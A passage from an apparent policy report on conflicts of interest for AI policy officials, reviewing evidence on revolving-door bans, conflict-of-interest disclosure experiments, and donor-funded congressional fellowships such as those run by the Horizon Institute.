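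Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street*, which used records from 2001 to 2016, found that some congressional staff moved into jobs that paid less than the threshold after the law passed. They were more likely to become lobbyists than similar colleagues and earned more revenue at the start of their lobbying careers, according to a summary by PoliSciData. The ban may therefore have missed the people with the most valuable contacts. This also makes Drutman and Cain's comparison harder to interpret, since their uncovered group would have included people who had deliberately avoided the rule.

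State bans produced even less change in who became a lobbyist. *The Declining Value of Revolving-Door Lobbyists* (Strickland, 2020) found that longer cooling-off periods had little or no effect on how many former state legislators became lobbyists. Turnover among their old colleagues mattered much more. As new members arrived, former members' connections lost value, and interest groups hired fewer of them. States choose their own laws, so comparisons between them could miss a modest effect, but Strickland's account fits well with the 24% fall in revenue after a senator leaves. It also suggests that a one-year wait does little if the official's friends are still in their posts when it ends.

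### Advice that nobody registers

Studies that count registered lobbyists leave out people who advise without registering. Strickland suggests in an article by the Public Affairs Council that cooling-off laws may lead former legislators to call themselves "consultants", whose work for clients is hidden from the public. A fall in registrations after a ban could therefore mean that fewer people are lobbying or that more are lobbying without registering.

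Federal law has the same gap. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis in 2013. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still advise the firm's lawyers and clients during his one-year bar.

Iowa, North Dakota and Maryland have tried to close this gap by banning all paid lobbying activity during the cooling-off period, not just contact with officials, according to Public Citizen's *Iowa, North Dakota and Maryland Lead the Way*. These bans target the problem more directly but are harder to enforce, because private conversations between consultants and clients don't appear in visitor logs or lobbying reports.

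### Did the public get anything?

Most of these studies examine only jobs or income, but *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) examines electricity prices in American states, where public utility commissioners regulate the power companies. If the hope of an industry job makes commissioners generous to those companies, a law limiting such jobs should lower prices.

According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues' summary, the laws held down prices for industrial customers for a while, but not for households or commercial customers. This is some evidence that limits can affect policy, but it is not very strong. The effect faded and reached only one group of customers, and states that pass such laws may also be changing their regulation in other ways.

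### Who stops applying

Those limits may have left the same states with less capable commissioners. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws had less expertise, served shorter terms and were less likely to work in the private sector afterwards. The comparison does not prove that the laws deterred experts, because states that already had weak commissioners, or a scandal, might have been more likely to pass such laws.

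A newer study, *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025), deals with that problem better by using the fact that states adopted revolving-door limits on legislators at different times. After a state adopted limits, fewer new candidates ran and sitting legislators became less likely to leave, so more elections went uncontested. The drop in new candidates was especially large among independents and moderates.

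Bans thus appear to shorten commissioners' terms but lengthen legislators' careers. Both findings could be right, because a ban makes a public job less attractive to take but also less attractive to leave, and which effect is stronger may depend on the job. Legislators also have to win elections, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to how engineers would respond to a ban.

The evidence is thinner for agency staff. The SEC had justified its exemption by saying the one-year bar made it hard to recruit talented people from industry. In 2013 it said it was "no longer experiencing undue hardship" in filling the posts, according to POGO's *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule*. These statements suggest that the bar's effect on recruitment varies over time, but they are the agency's own account of its hiring rather than a measurement of who applied.

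In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model, a two-year ban reduces the number of people willing to work in government by just 0.13%. That estimate depends on an assumption about how strongly people respond to lifetime pay. It also doesn't account for skill, so it would not show if an agency filled every post but lost the three applicants it most wanted.

Given these mixed results, a uniform ban looks hard to defend. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that limits should depend on the agency someone leaves and the role they take next. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) finds, in a theoretical model, that it is usually more efficient to decide whether an official may take an industry job based on what they reported about the firm than to ban all such jobs. A testing body could, for instance, delay a move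 to a lab only for evaluators who had cleared that lab's model. But an evaluator who wanted to make that move would then have a reason to find fault with the model.

### What carries over to AI policy staff

The patent study is probably the best guide to how government evaluators of AI models might behave. Like patent examiners, evaluators make technical judgements about particular companies that pay much better than the government and may want to hire them. Their managers may also struggle to check the details. Some evaluators could therefore plausibly go easier on a lab they hoped to join, perhaps without noticing.

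The SEC findings are a reason not to assume that all evaluators would go easy on a lab that might hire them. A lab that wants to find its own models' weaknesses has good reason to hire the evaluator who found the most. The incentive is likely to be worse for an official whose main value to a lab is political goodwill, since being tough on the lab would not demonstrate that value.

Pay in shares could make the temptation stronger. Charles-Cadogan models a regulator's future job as a financial option, worth the share of the company's value that the regulator would receive minus the regulator's current pay, or zero if that is negative. Suppose an official earning $180,000 could expect a package worth one-millionth of a $500 billion lab, or $500,000. The official would gain $320,000 by moving. If the lab's value rose by 20%, the gain would rise by 31%, to $420,000. The model isn't evidence that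 regulators behave this way, and it matters less if a lab sets its stock awards in dollars, because a higher valuation then means fewer shares.

The findings on pay thresholds apply less directly. Most engineers and policy staff earn too little for the federal one-year bar to cover them, so they have no need to avoid it. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, the US testing body, was among the 33 agencies where staff clustered below the pay threshold, but the payroll records end in 2021, before CAISI existed. The findings still support basing coverage under a new rule for AI evaluators on the work people did, not their salary.

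A revolving-door ban could have more effect in AI than it did in Congress. Many congressional staff have similar contacts, but very few people have tested several labs' unreleased models, so a lab might not find an equally knowledgeable colleague whom the ban didn't cover. A ban could also do more harm in AI. Someone who expects to return to industry after two years in government would lose a larger share of their career to a long ban than a lifelong civil servant would, and because so few people have this experience, the agency would have fewer candidates to replace them.

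Almost none of this evidence concerns donors or social movements. *The New Revolving Door* (Vandenbergh, Gilligan and Feuerman, 2020) describes how people increasingly move between environmental advocacy groups and companies, but this does not show whether officials favour an advocacy group or foundation that might hire them. Officials could have an incentive to do so, although these jobs usually pay less, and it would be even harder to tell whether an official acted out of shared beliefs or in the hope of a job.

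No study appears to have tested whether job prospects or cooling-off rules change the decisions of AI policy staff. The patent office example suggests how to test this. A testing body could assign evaluators to models at random, keep each person's initial findings, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Years later, researchers could check whether evaluators had been more generous than their colleagues to the labs, advocacy groups or funders that later hired them. With only a few dozen evaluators, the results would be very uncertain unless several countries pooled their records. Testing bodies would have to start keeping those records now, because nobody can reconstruct an evaluator's initial findings after the evaluator has left.

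## Does disclosing a tie reduce its influence?

Disclosure often does little to protect the people who receive advice. In several experiments, advisers who had to reveal a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and their listeners did not discount it enough. But disclosure can still be useful. A manager who knows about someone's tie can take them off a decision, and people sometimes turn down a tie because they would have to declare it.

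An institution therefore has to decide what a declaration is for. When an official tells an ethics office about shares in a lab, only that office needs to read the declaration, provided it acts on it. When an author discloses a tie to a lab on the first page of a policy paper, each reader has to judge how far to trust the argument. A rule that makes consultants publish their clients may have its main effect before anyone reads the list, if consultants drop clients that would look bad. Evidence for one of these effects does not show that disclosure has the others.

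### Telling someone who can act

Most disclosure experiments involve advisers and the people they advise, not managers. The case for telling a manager about a tie is mainly practical. The manager only needs to know that the tie exists and who else could do the work, and doesn't have to estimate how biased the person is.

Declaring a tie is not much of a safeguard if nobody's duties change as a result. On the US drug advisory committees described earlier, members often declared conflicts but very rarely had to step aside, though some of those conflicts were probably too small to matter. Sah (2023) argues in *The paradox of disclosure* that policy should shift from revealing conflicts to resolving them.

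### Warning the audience

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) provides the best-known evidence that warnings can backfire. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results. In the study, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators and valued six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and got a written suggestion from an adviser.

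The jars held $18.16 on average, and estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, estimators could read about it in a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

| Average per round | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
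|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the suggestions, so they made larger errors. They also seem to have earned less while their advisers earned more, although both differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

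Cain offers two explanations for why disclosing a tie may make advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount the advice. They may also feel less guilty about giving bad advice once the listener has been warned, which the researchers call "moral licensing". *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later examined both mechanisms.

The coin jars were an awkward test because nearly everyone undervalued them, so inflated advice sometimes pushed people towards the right answer. In the disclosure group, the average guess was almost exactly right even though individual guesses were further off. Cain therefore ran another experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out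 the disclosure by hand. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who disclosed their conflict suggested $255,394.

This time, estimators did discount the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict. In 2019 Sah repeated the main house-price experiment from the 2011 article, and advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. But like Cain and colleagues, she found that disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. So there is stronger evidence that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate than that it leaves listeners worse off. Still, disclosure rules exist to protect listeners, so even a neutral effect on them is a poor result.

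Other experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm, according to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020). Cain and Banker doubt that these results apply to medicine, because disclosure worked best where the experiment made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. The same doubt applies to AI policy, because an adviser with lab shares usually believes their own advice, and the people they advise aren't told the right answer afterwards.

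Competition between advisers might help more than disclosure. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect, and suggests that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A government could copy this by asking several experts the same question, but that would achieve little if they all used to work for the same lab.

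### When a warning sounds like a request

People may follow advice they distrust because they don't want to let the adviser down. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) tested this with 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh. Half were advisers and half were choosers, who picked one of two dice lotteries for small prizes. Lottery A was clearly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Most advisers would get their own roll of the dice only if the chooser picked lottery B. The choosers could see all the prizes, so they did not need the adviser's expertise.

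When advisers did not disclose their conflict of interest, 42% of choosers picked the worse lottery. When advisers told choosers in a note that they would gain from that choice, the figure rose to 76%. Choosers whose advisers had recommended the worse lottery trusted the advice less after disclosure, but felt more uncomfortable about rejecting it. In a version with bigger prizes, disclosure raised the share choosing the worse lottery from 30% to 75%.

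The pressure depended on who disclosed the conflict and whether the adviser knew about the disclosure. In a later experiment, 77% chose the worse lottery when the adviser disclosed the conflict personally. The share fell to 60% when the researchers disclosed it with the adviser's knowledge, and to 43% when they did so without the adviser's knowledge.

Privacy also made people less likely to choose the worse lottery. In another version, 71% of people chose the worse lottery in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, but only 41% stuck with it once the adviser had left and they could change their minds. Disclosure still had some effect in private. Among people who made their only choice alone, 42% picked the worse lottery after a disclosure, compared with 12% without one.

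Officials would probably be less willing to approve a bad licensing rule to spare an acquaintance's feelings than these people were to give up a gift card. But they might agree to a meeting or soften a sentence in a draft. As a simple precaution, a committee's secretary could circulate advisers' declarations before a meeting, and the members could decide after the advisers have left.

### Turning down the tie

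Disclosure looks much better when the adviser can avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) first tested a conflict that advisers could not avoid. The 97 advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, while the people they advised could see only a corner of it. Advisers earned more if the other person guessed too high. As in the coin-jar experiment, disclosure backfired. Advisers overstated the number by 92 dots on average when they had to disclose the conflict and by 29 when they did not.

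The researchers then let a new group of advisers choose between earning $5 if the other person's guess was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The second option gave the adviser a conflict of interest. When the choice stayed secret, 63% of advisers accepted the conflict. When they had to disclose it, only 33% did. The people they advised earned $1.73 on average with disclosure and $0.71 without it. Most of the advisers who refused the conflict gave an ethical reason.

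In a larger experiment with 248 advisers, mandatory disclosure cut the share who accepted the conflict of interest from 39% to 16%. Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well, at 23%, but the researchers had told advisers that the other person would know if they had chosen to say nothing. Every adviser who had refused the conflict chose to say so. Outside a laboratory, readers may not notice that a declaration is missing.

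These results apply to ties that people can still refuse, such as a consulting contract, a paid trip or a seat on a lab's advisory board. They are weak evidence about a former job or a spouse's career. An engineer who has spent four years at a lab cannot undo that, so disclosing it may create a risk of exaggerated advice without deterring anything. Shares fall in between, because the owner can sell them if there is a market.

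Field evidence from medicine is mixed. Sah and Loewenstein cite the District of Columbia, where drug companies had to disclose their marketing costs. The companies' spending, including gifts to doctors, trended downwards from 2007 to 2010. A trend in one city is weak evidence, and the researchers could not tell whether doctors had refused gifts or companies had stopped offering them. They also report that many American medical centres adopted stronger conflict-of-interest policies after a student association began grading them. But Deck and Tracy mention field evidence that payments rose for doctors who accepted more than $100. Those payments may have risen because published figures show doctors what their colleagues are getting.

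### Does disclosure put good candidates off?

Studies of politicians suggest that financial disclosure drives some people out of public life, and that the public may lose little when many of them leave. Since November 2003, candidates for Indian state assemblies have had to publish their assets and those of their spouses and dependants. *Financial disclosure and political selection* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2019) compared 11 states that voted in the 18 months before the change with 11 that voted in the 18 months after it.

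The first round of disclosure forms had no effect on whether incumbents stood again. By the next election, voters could compare two forms and see how much richer a politician had become in office. The share of incumbents standing again then fell about 13 percentage points, from roughly 75%. Runners-up from the previous election were as likely to stand as before.

The researchers think incumbents more likely left to avoid suspicion about money they had made in office than because they disliked publicity. A dislike of publicity would probably have led some runners-up to drop out too, and some people to leave as soon as the forms came in. Voters seem to have preferred the incumbents who stayed. In rematches between an incumbent and the previous runner-up, incumbents were 5.7 percentage points less likely to win before disclosure, but 4.1 points more likely to win after it. Fisman (2018) warned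 that it was too soon to judge the long-term effects, because politicians might get better at hiding their wealth.

Russia extended its disclosure law to candidates for local office in 2015. *Indecent Disclosures* (Szakonyi, 2022) used data on 25,642 elections and found that roughly 25% fewer incumbents sought re-election. There were also 10% fewer candidates with suspicious financial histories, such as links to cash businesses that may have been evading tax. The effects were stronger where the media were freer and the police had the resources to check the forms. In a blog post, *New Research on the Effect of Income and Asset Disclosures* (2021), Szakonyi acknowledged that he had no measure of whether corruption itself fell. Some of the incumbents who left may have been honest people who disliked the forms.

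Politicians are used to scrutiny, so these studies are only a rough guide to how engineers would react. An engineer may have made a fortune at a lab properly and still want to keep it private. The Indian result is mildly reassuring, because publishing the size of people's wealth did not by itself drive them away. It also suggests asking for declarations every year, so that an ethics office can see what has changed. Sending the exact figures only to that office, as happens with less senior American officials, would avoid most of the loss of privacy, but the Russian result suggests that someone would then have to check them.

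### Five authors out of seventeen

In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of risk before adopting far-reaching AI rules. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, five of them had company ties that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research. The others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks and Anyscale, which future AI rules might affect.

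In October 2024, a note was added to the article saying that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and that the piece reflected only their personal views. The note did not name the authors or the companies. *Pitfalls* calls the omission a breach of ethical standards for research, and argues that a policymaker might read the article very differently if they knew about the ties.

The criticism of the omission seems fair, and the note did little to fix the omission. Cain's dissertation describes an experiment that he and Moore ran with 112 students, who answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some got a vague warning that the source "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another", while others learned exactly which way the source wanted them to answer. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings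 made a significant difference.

That experiment also gives some reason to doubt that readers would have discounted the article correctly if it had named the companies. But a legislator's aide who saw Meta on the author list could have asked someone without a company tie for a second opinion, which would have been more useful than discounting the article.

The ties do not show that the argument was wrong or that any author wrote it to help a company. Twelve of the authors were not on the list of five, and *Pitfalls* notes that people who call for evidence-based AI policy are varied and often disagree. *Pitfalls* also favours earlier action on regulation, and its complaint covers only for-profit ties. By the same test, researchers who call for faster regulation should name any safety-minded foundation that pays their salaries, and those who oppose it should name any investor network that pays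 theirs.

### A model declaration for an AI policy adviser

Suppose an adviser joins a ministry to work on licensing rules for frontier models. The declaration below covers five kinds of tie, with invented entries.

| Tie | Example entry | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | "I own 300 shares in Lab A, worth about $26,000. I have no other AI investments outside diversified funds." | Ethics office: everything. Manager: the company and any recusal required. Public: the company and a broad value band. |
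| Promised pay | "Lab A will pay me a deferred bonus of $20,000 in March 2027." | The same as for equity. |
| Salary funders in the past two years | "Foundation B paid for my fellowship at Think Tank C until June 2026." | Everyone, including the dates. |
| Job talks | "I have been discussing a post with Lab D since 3 November 2026." | Ethics office and manager immediately. Public: only if the adviser accepts the job. |
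| Close family ties | "My spouse works for Lab E and owns shares in it." | Ethics office: the relative's name, job and holdings. Manager: the company and the kind of tie. Public: the company only. |

The adviser should end the form with "I have no other ties of these kinds" and the date. That sentence lets people with few ties benefit from the form and makes it harder to leave out a tie by accident.

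The form's funding line should name whoever originally provided the money, not just the think tank or university that passed it on. This line can be fully public because it reveals little about the adviser's private finances. Discussions about a future job need more privacy, since an adviser who expects to read about them in the press may not report them. The manager can still reassign the adviser's work the same day. The form leaves out membership of campaign groups, which raises separate legal questions.

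The manager should write next to each entry on the disclosure form what will change as a result, or why nothing needs to. The adviser should update the form every year and within a few days of any new tie. Candidates should see the form before they accept the job, while they can still turn down a consulting contract or arrange to sell their shares.

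## What rules apply when a donor pays the salary?

An outside organisation can pay someone to work in the American government only under a scheme that allows it. Federal agencies borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, and the House and Senate take fellows under their own ethics rules. As written, these rules work reasonably well when the organisation paying the salary would profit from the person's work, but they work badly when a foundation with views on policy pays through another non-profit, because they mostly cover the non-profit and not its donors.

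British departments borrow people through secondments, in which someone works temporarily for one organisation while keeping a job or salary at another.

| Arrangement | Who employs the person | Which conflict rules apply | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to a US agency | The lender, or the agency if it makes a temporary appointment | The federal criminal laws on conflicts and outside pay | No regular list of who pays whom |
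| House fellowship | Usually the sponsor | No duties that benefit the sponsor | No required report of who pays |
| Senate fellowship | Usually the sponsor | No work related to the interests of the company or industry that pays | A quarterly form with the sponsor's name and the fellow's pay |
| Secondment to a UK department | Usually the home organisation | Civil service standards, through the secondment agreement | No equivalent of the Senate form |

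### Borrowed staff in federal agencies

Section 209 bans outside pay for federal work, but the 1970 Act lets universities, state governments and some non-profits lend people to an agency and keep paying them. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the agency and the lender sign a written agreement for up to two years, which the agency can extend by two more. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. Companies can't lend staff this way, so the Tech Force needed a different arrangement for its recruits from industry.

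Section 208 applies to borrowed staff. It covers their own financial interests and their employer's, but not those of the employer's donors. Suppose an investor in an AI lab gives money to a non-profit, which lends a fellow to an agency. If the fellow has no financial stake in the lab, they can lawfully work on rules that affect it. The same work could be a crime if the lab employed the fellow directly.

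Some of the conditions don't suit AI fellowships well. The lender must have employed the person for at least 90 days in a career position. Agencies should not offer borrowed staff permanent jobs, because OPM does not want people to use the scheme to change careers. Many fellowships, however, exist to start people on careers in government. OPM also expects the organisation that benefits most to bear most of the cost, so an agency that gets a free AI expert should be able to explain what the lender gains.

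OPM's list of participating organisations relies on data from 2010. The text of the regulations in force in June 2026 dates mainly from 2006, according to eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006).

### Fellows in Congress

The House bans private support for official work but makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), still the current edition in August 2026, gives the example of a drug company scientist whose employer pays her salary while she spends a year with the Science Committee. She may do this if she doesn't work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. Members can choose their own fellows but can't raise money for a programme that places fellows in their offices.

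A fellow on an outside payroll is not a House employee, so the House technically cannot enforce its rules against them. The House Ethics Committee recommends that offices have fellows agree to behave in a way that reflects well on the House.

The Senate Ethics Manual bars fellows from work that touches the interests of the "individual company or industry" paying them, as quoted in POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. That wording fits a drug company but much less clearly covers a foundation, although the manual also tells offices to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest involving a private sponsor.

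The Senate requires a supervising senator to report who pays a fellow, and how much, when the work begins, every quarter, and when it ends. The form, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), requires the name of the sponsoring organisation but not the names of its donors. Well-paid fellows must also file personal financial disclosures. The threshold was $132,552 a year in 2021 (Senate Ethics Committee, 2021).

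Many offices have ignored these requirements. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* compared Senate records with a science association's list of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018. Only 30% of the fellows had submitted both required forms. About 14% of the 442 reports the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018 did not name the source of the money. Anyone who wanted to read the reports had to visit a Senate office.

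In Britain, Members of Parliament face stricter disclosure rules than government departments do. An MP who accepts a free secondee from an outside organisation must register the help as a donation and state its value. A department can host someone on a donor's payroll without routinely publishing the donor's name.

### The Horizon fellows

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the funder's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

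The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that started in 2022 with a grant of nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy. Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation in the Senate each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, also had one. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI, and so had ties to both a lab and a donor. A Senate form that named Horizon as the sponsor would not show the tie to OpenAI.

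Open Philanthropy had its own links to the labs. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, a senior Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

Tim Stretton of POGO told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their funder could gain. In his view, the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

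That last description goes too far. Open Philanthropy was not an AI company, its spokesperson said the OpenAI grant was not an equity investment, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. The labs did not all want licensing, either. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for it, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it that June. Stretton's objection about policy interests is stronger, because a foundation can have a strong interest in a law without making money from it.

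Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices, and that it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

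An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 weakens the reply about screening. The people it invited to apply included those who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks". But it also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview, and Horizon's later description of the fellowship left out the reference to shared interests.

None of this shows that a fellow changed a bill to please a donor. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said his fellow always worked under senior staff. Blumenthal's office said the senator made his own decisions, but would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

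#### Horizon since 2023

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026 and was preparing another 35, its largest group yet, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. For the 2027 group, Horizon offers one to two years of funding and salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also found that Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentioned work "supporting export controls" on technology. Many effective altruists favour such controls on advanced chips, but so do national security hawks with no connection to the movement. Horizon told the newspaper that host organisations entirely determine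 what fellows work on. A person close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism.

Horizon's funding is now harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave 39% of this ($11.8 million). About 59% came through organisations that manage donor-advised funds, which pass on money from individual donors and need not publish the donors' names. Horizon may have found many new supporters, or a few existing ones may be giving by different routes.

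Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs. This rules out grants from a lab but not gifts from someone who owns shares in it. Horizon's tax filing, as reproduced by Civic Intelligence, mentions a conflict-of-interest policy for selecting fellows, which Horizon provides on request. But a conflict may not appear until after selection, when a fellow's host office assigns them a bill.

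### Nuclear engineers and Eric Schmidt

Industry groups have paid for congressional fellows for decades. In 2016 Benjamin Reinke worked for a Senate committee while the American Nuclear Society, a scientific body with many members in the nuclear industry, paid him $60,000. He helped with a large energy bill that would have let private companies test experimental reactors at government sites. The society had lobbied for nuclear measures that became part of the bill. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) said the arrangement appeared to break Senate rules, though the public record did not show which sections Reinke had worked on. The society said it kept an "arms-length relationship" with its fellows and complied with ethics law.

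The American Nuclear Society still presents such work as a success. Its *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* highlights the work two of its fellows did on the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the approval of new reactors.

The financial conflict is clearer in Reinke's case than in Horizon's, because his sponsor had itself lobbied and its members stood to gain. But his sponsor was also much easier to identify, because his Senate form listed the organisation that wanted the policy. A Horizon fellow's form would list only the intermediary. Both fellowships put people to work on subjects their funders cared about, so a rule based on policy interests should treat them alike.

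Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's funding is a closer parallel to Open Philanthropy's. Politico reported in March 2022 that his philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid two employees of the White House science office, and that the office's general counsel at the time had raised ethical concerns. Schmidt was also investing in technology companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's AI Bill of Rights, told Politico in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook". The two donors disagreed about much of AI policy, but both funded officials through an intermediary, and in both cases the usual conflict rules did not cover the donor's investments.

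### Why a donor tie differs from a lab tie

A donor-paid fellow usually earns the same salary whether a bill passes or fails, unlike the Anthropic engineer with 800 restricted stock units, who gets richer if a government decision raises the company's share price.

The fellowship ends within a year or two, and the pressure comes from knowing that the next job may depend on the same funder. By late 2023 Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and more than $15 million that year to the think tank RAND. Both work on AI policy and hosted Horizon fellows. Horizon also runs a programme that gives people entering AI policy up to $100,000 each, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. A fellow who hopes for one of these jobs or grants has a reason not to annoy the funder,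 even if nobody there asks for anything.

This dependence weakens if the government hires the fellow, who then no longer needs the donor's money. TechCongress, another fellowship that places technologists in Congress, had placed 130 people by December 2025, and 35 of them had become or were becoming congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Such hiring may be the best way to end the tie to the donor, though critics tend to treat it as proof of the donor's lasting influence.

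Donors can also have influence without pressuring the fellows, by paying for people who already agree with them. Those people would give the same advice on a public salary, but the donor's money puts more of them in a position to give it.

### What the safeguards would cost

If many donors pay into a pooled fund, a fellow has less reason to worry about any one of them. But capping a donor's share can shrink the fund. If Horizon had refused to take more than 20% of its money from Good Ventures, and no other donor had filled the gap, the grants it received for 2022 to 2024 would have fallen from $30.1 million to $22.8 million. The missing $7.3 million would pay about 54 fellows for a year at $134,000, the midpoint of Horizon's advertised salary range. Pooling also achieves little if all the donors want the same policy.

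The donor should have no role in selecting or placing fellows. This rule is easy to adopt, and Open Philanthropy said it had never played an active part in either. But a donor can still choose which fellowship to fund, and may know what sort of people apply. The programme should also limit contact between donor and fellows during the fellowship. POGO, which sponsors fellows, restricts its discussions with them to pay and other employment matters.

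The Senate could add a line to its form naming anyone who provides more than, say, a tenth of the sponsor's income, and the House could adopt the same form. An office that knows the original source of a staffer's salary can give a sensitive bill to someone else, which it can't do if the form names only an intermediary. The paperwork would be trivial, but some donors would stop giving to avoid publicity. A legal duty to name donors could also meet constitutional objections, which a sponsor can avoid by publishing the names voluntarily.

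**Subject limits.** Stretton's rule addresses the problem most directly but has the greatest drawbacks. If a donor has views on all of AI policy, a strict version would forbid an AI expert to work on AI. A narrower version could keep fellows away from bills on which the funder has lobbied or taken a public position. Blumenthal's fellow might then explain how frontier models work but not draft the licensing bill. The office would need an up-to-date list of the funder's positions, and it would lose some of the fellow's help when it wanted it.

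POGO requires its fellows to agree not to work on issues that would directly or indirectly benefit the organisation. Even this rule takes judgement to apply, because POGO campaigns on oversight of the whole federal government and has placed fellows with congressional committees.

Congress could hire the experts itself. Salaries for 35 people at $134,000 each would cost about $4.7 million a year, which is small for a legislature but far more than most offices could spare. Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that members of both parties were again trying in November 2026 to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. A permanent office would give experts a career that did not depend on the next grant, but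 it would still have to ask recruits who had paid them before and whether they expected to go back.

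## Can a party or public employer act on membership of an organised group?

A political party can usually expel people for belonging to a rival organisation, but a public employer has much less freedom to act on membership. Although courts in Europe and the United States have let governments ask about some memberships and restrict some political activity, they have repeatedly stopped governments from sacking or prosecuting people merely for belonging to a group.

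An official who believes that AI development should slow down may also belong to a group that campaigns for a slowdown, paying dues and going to meetings. A few officials might also agree to act on the group's instructions, for example by clearing draft rules with it. The belief and the membership may both influence an official's advice, but only the agreement gives outsiders control over it. The same distinctions apply to an official who thinks AI regulation is harmful and belongs to an investors' network that opposes it.

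### An old accusation

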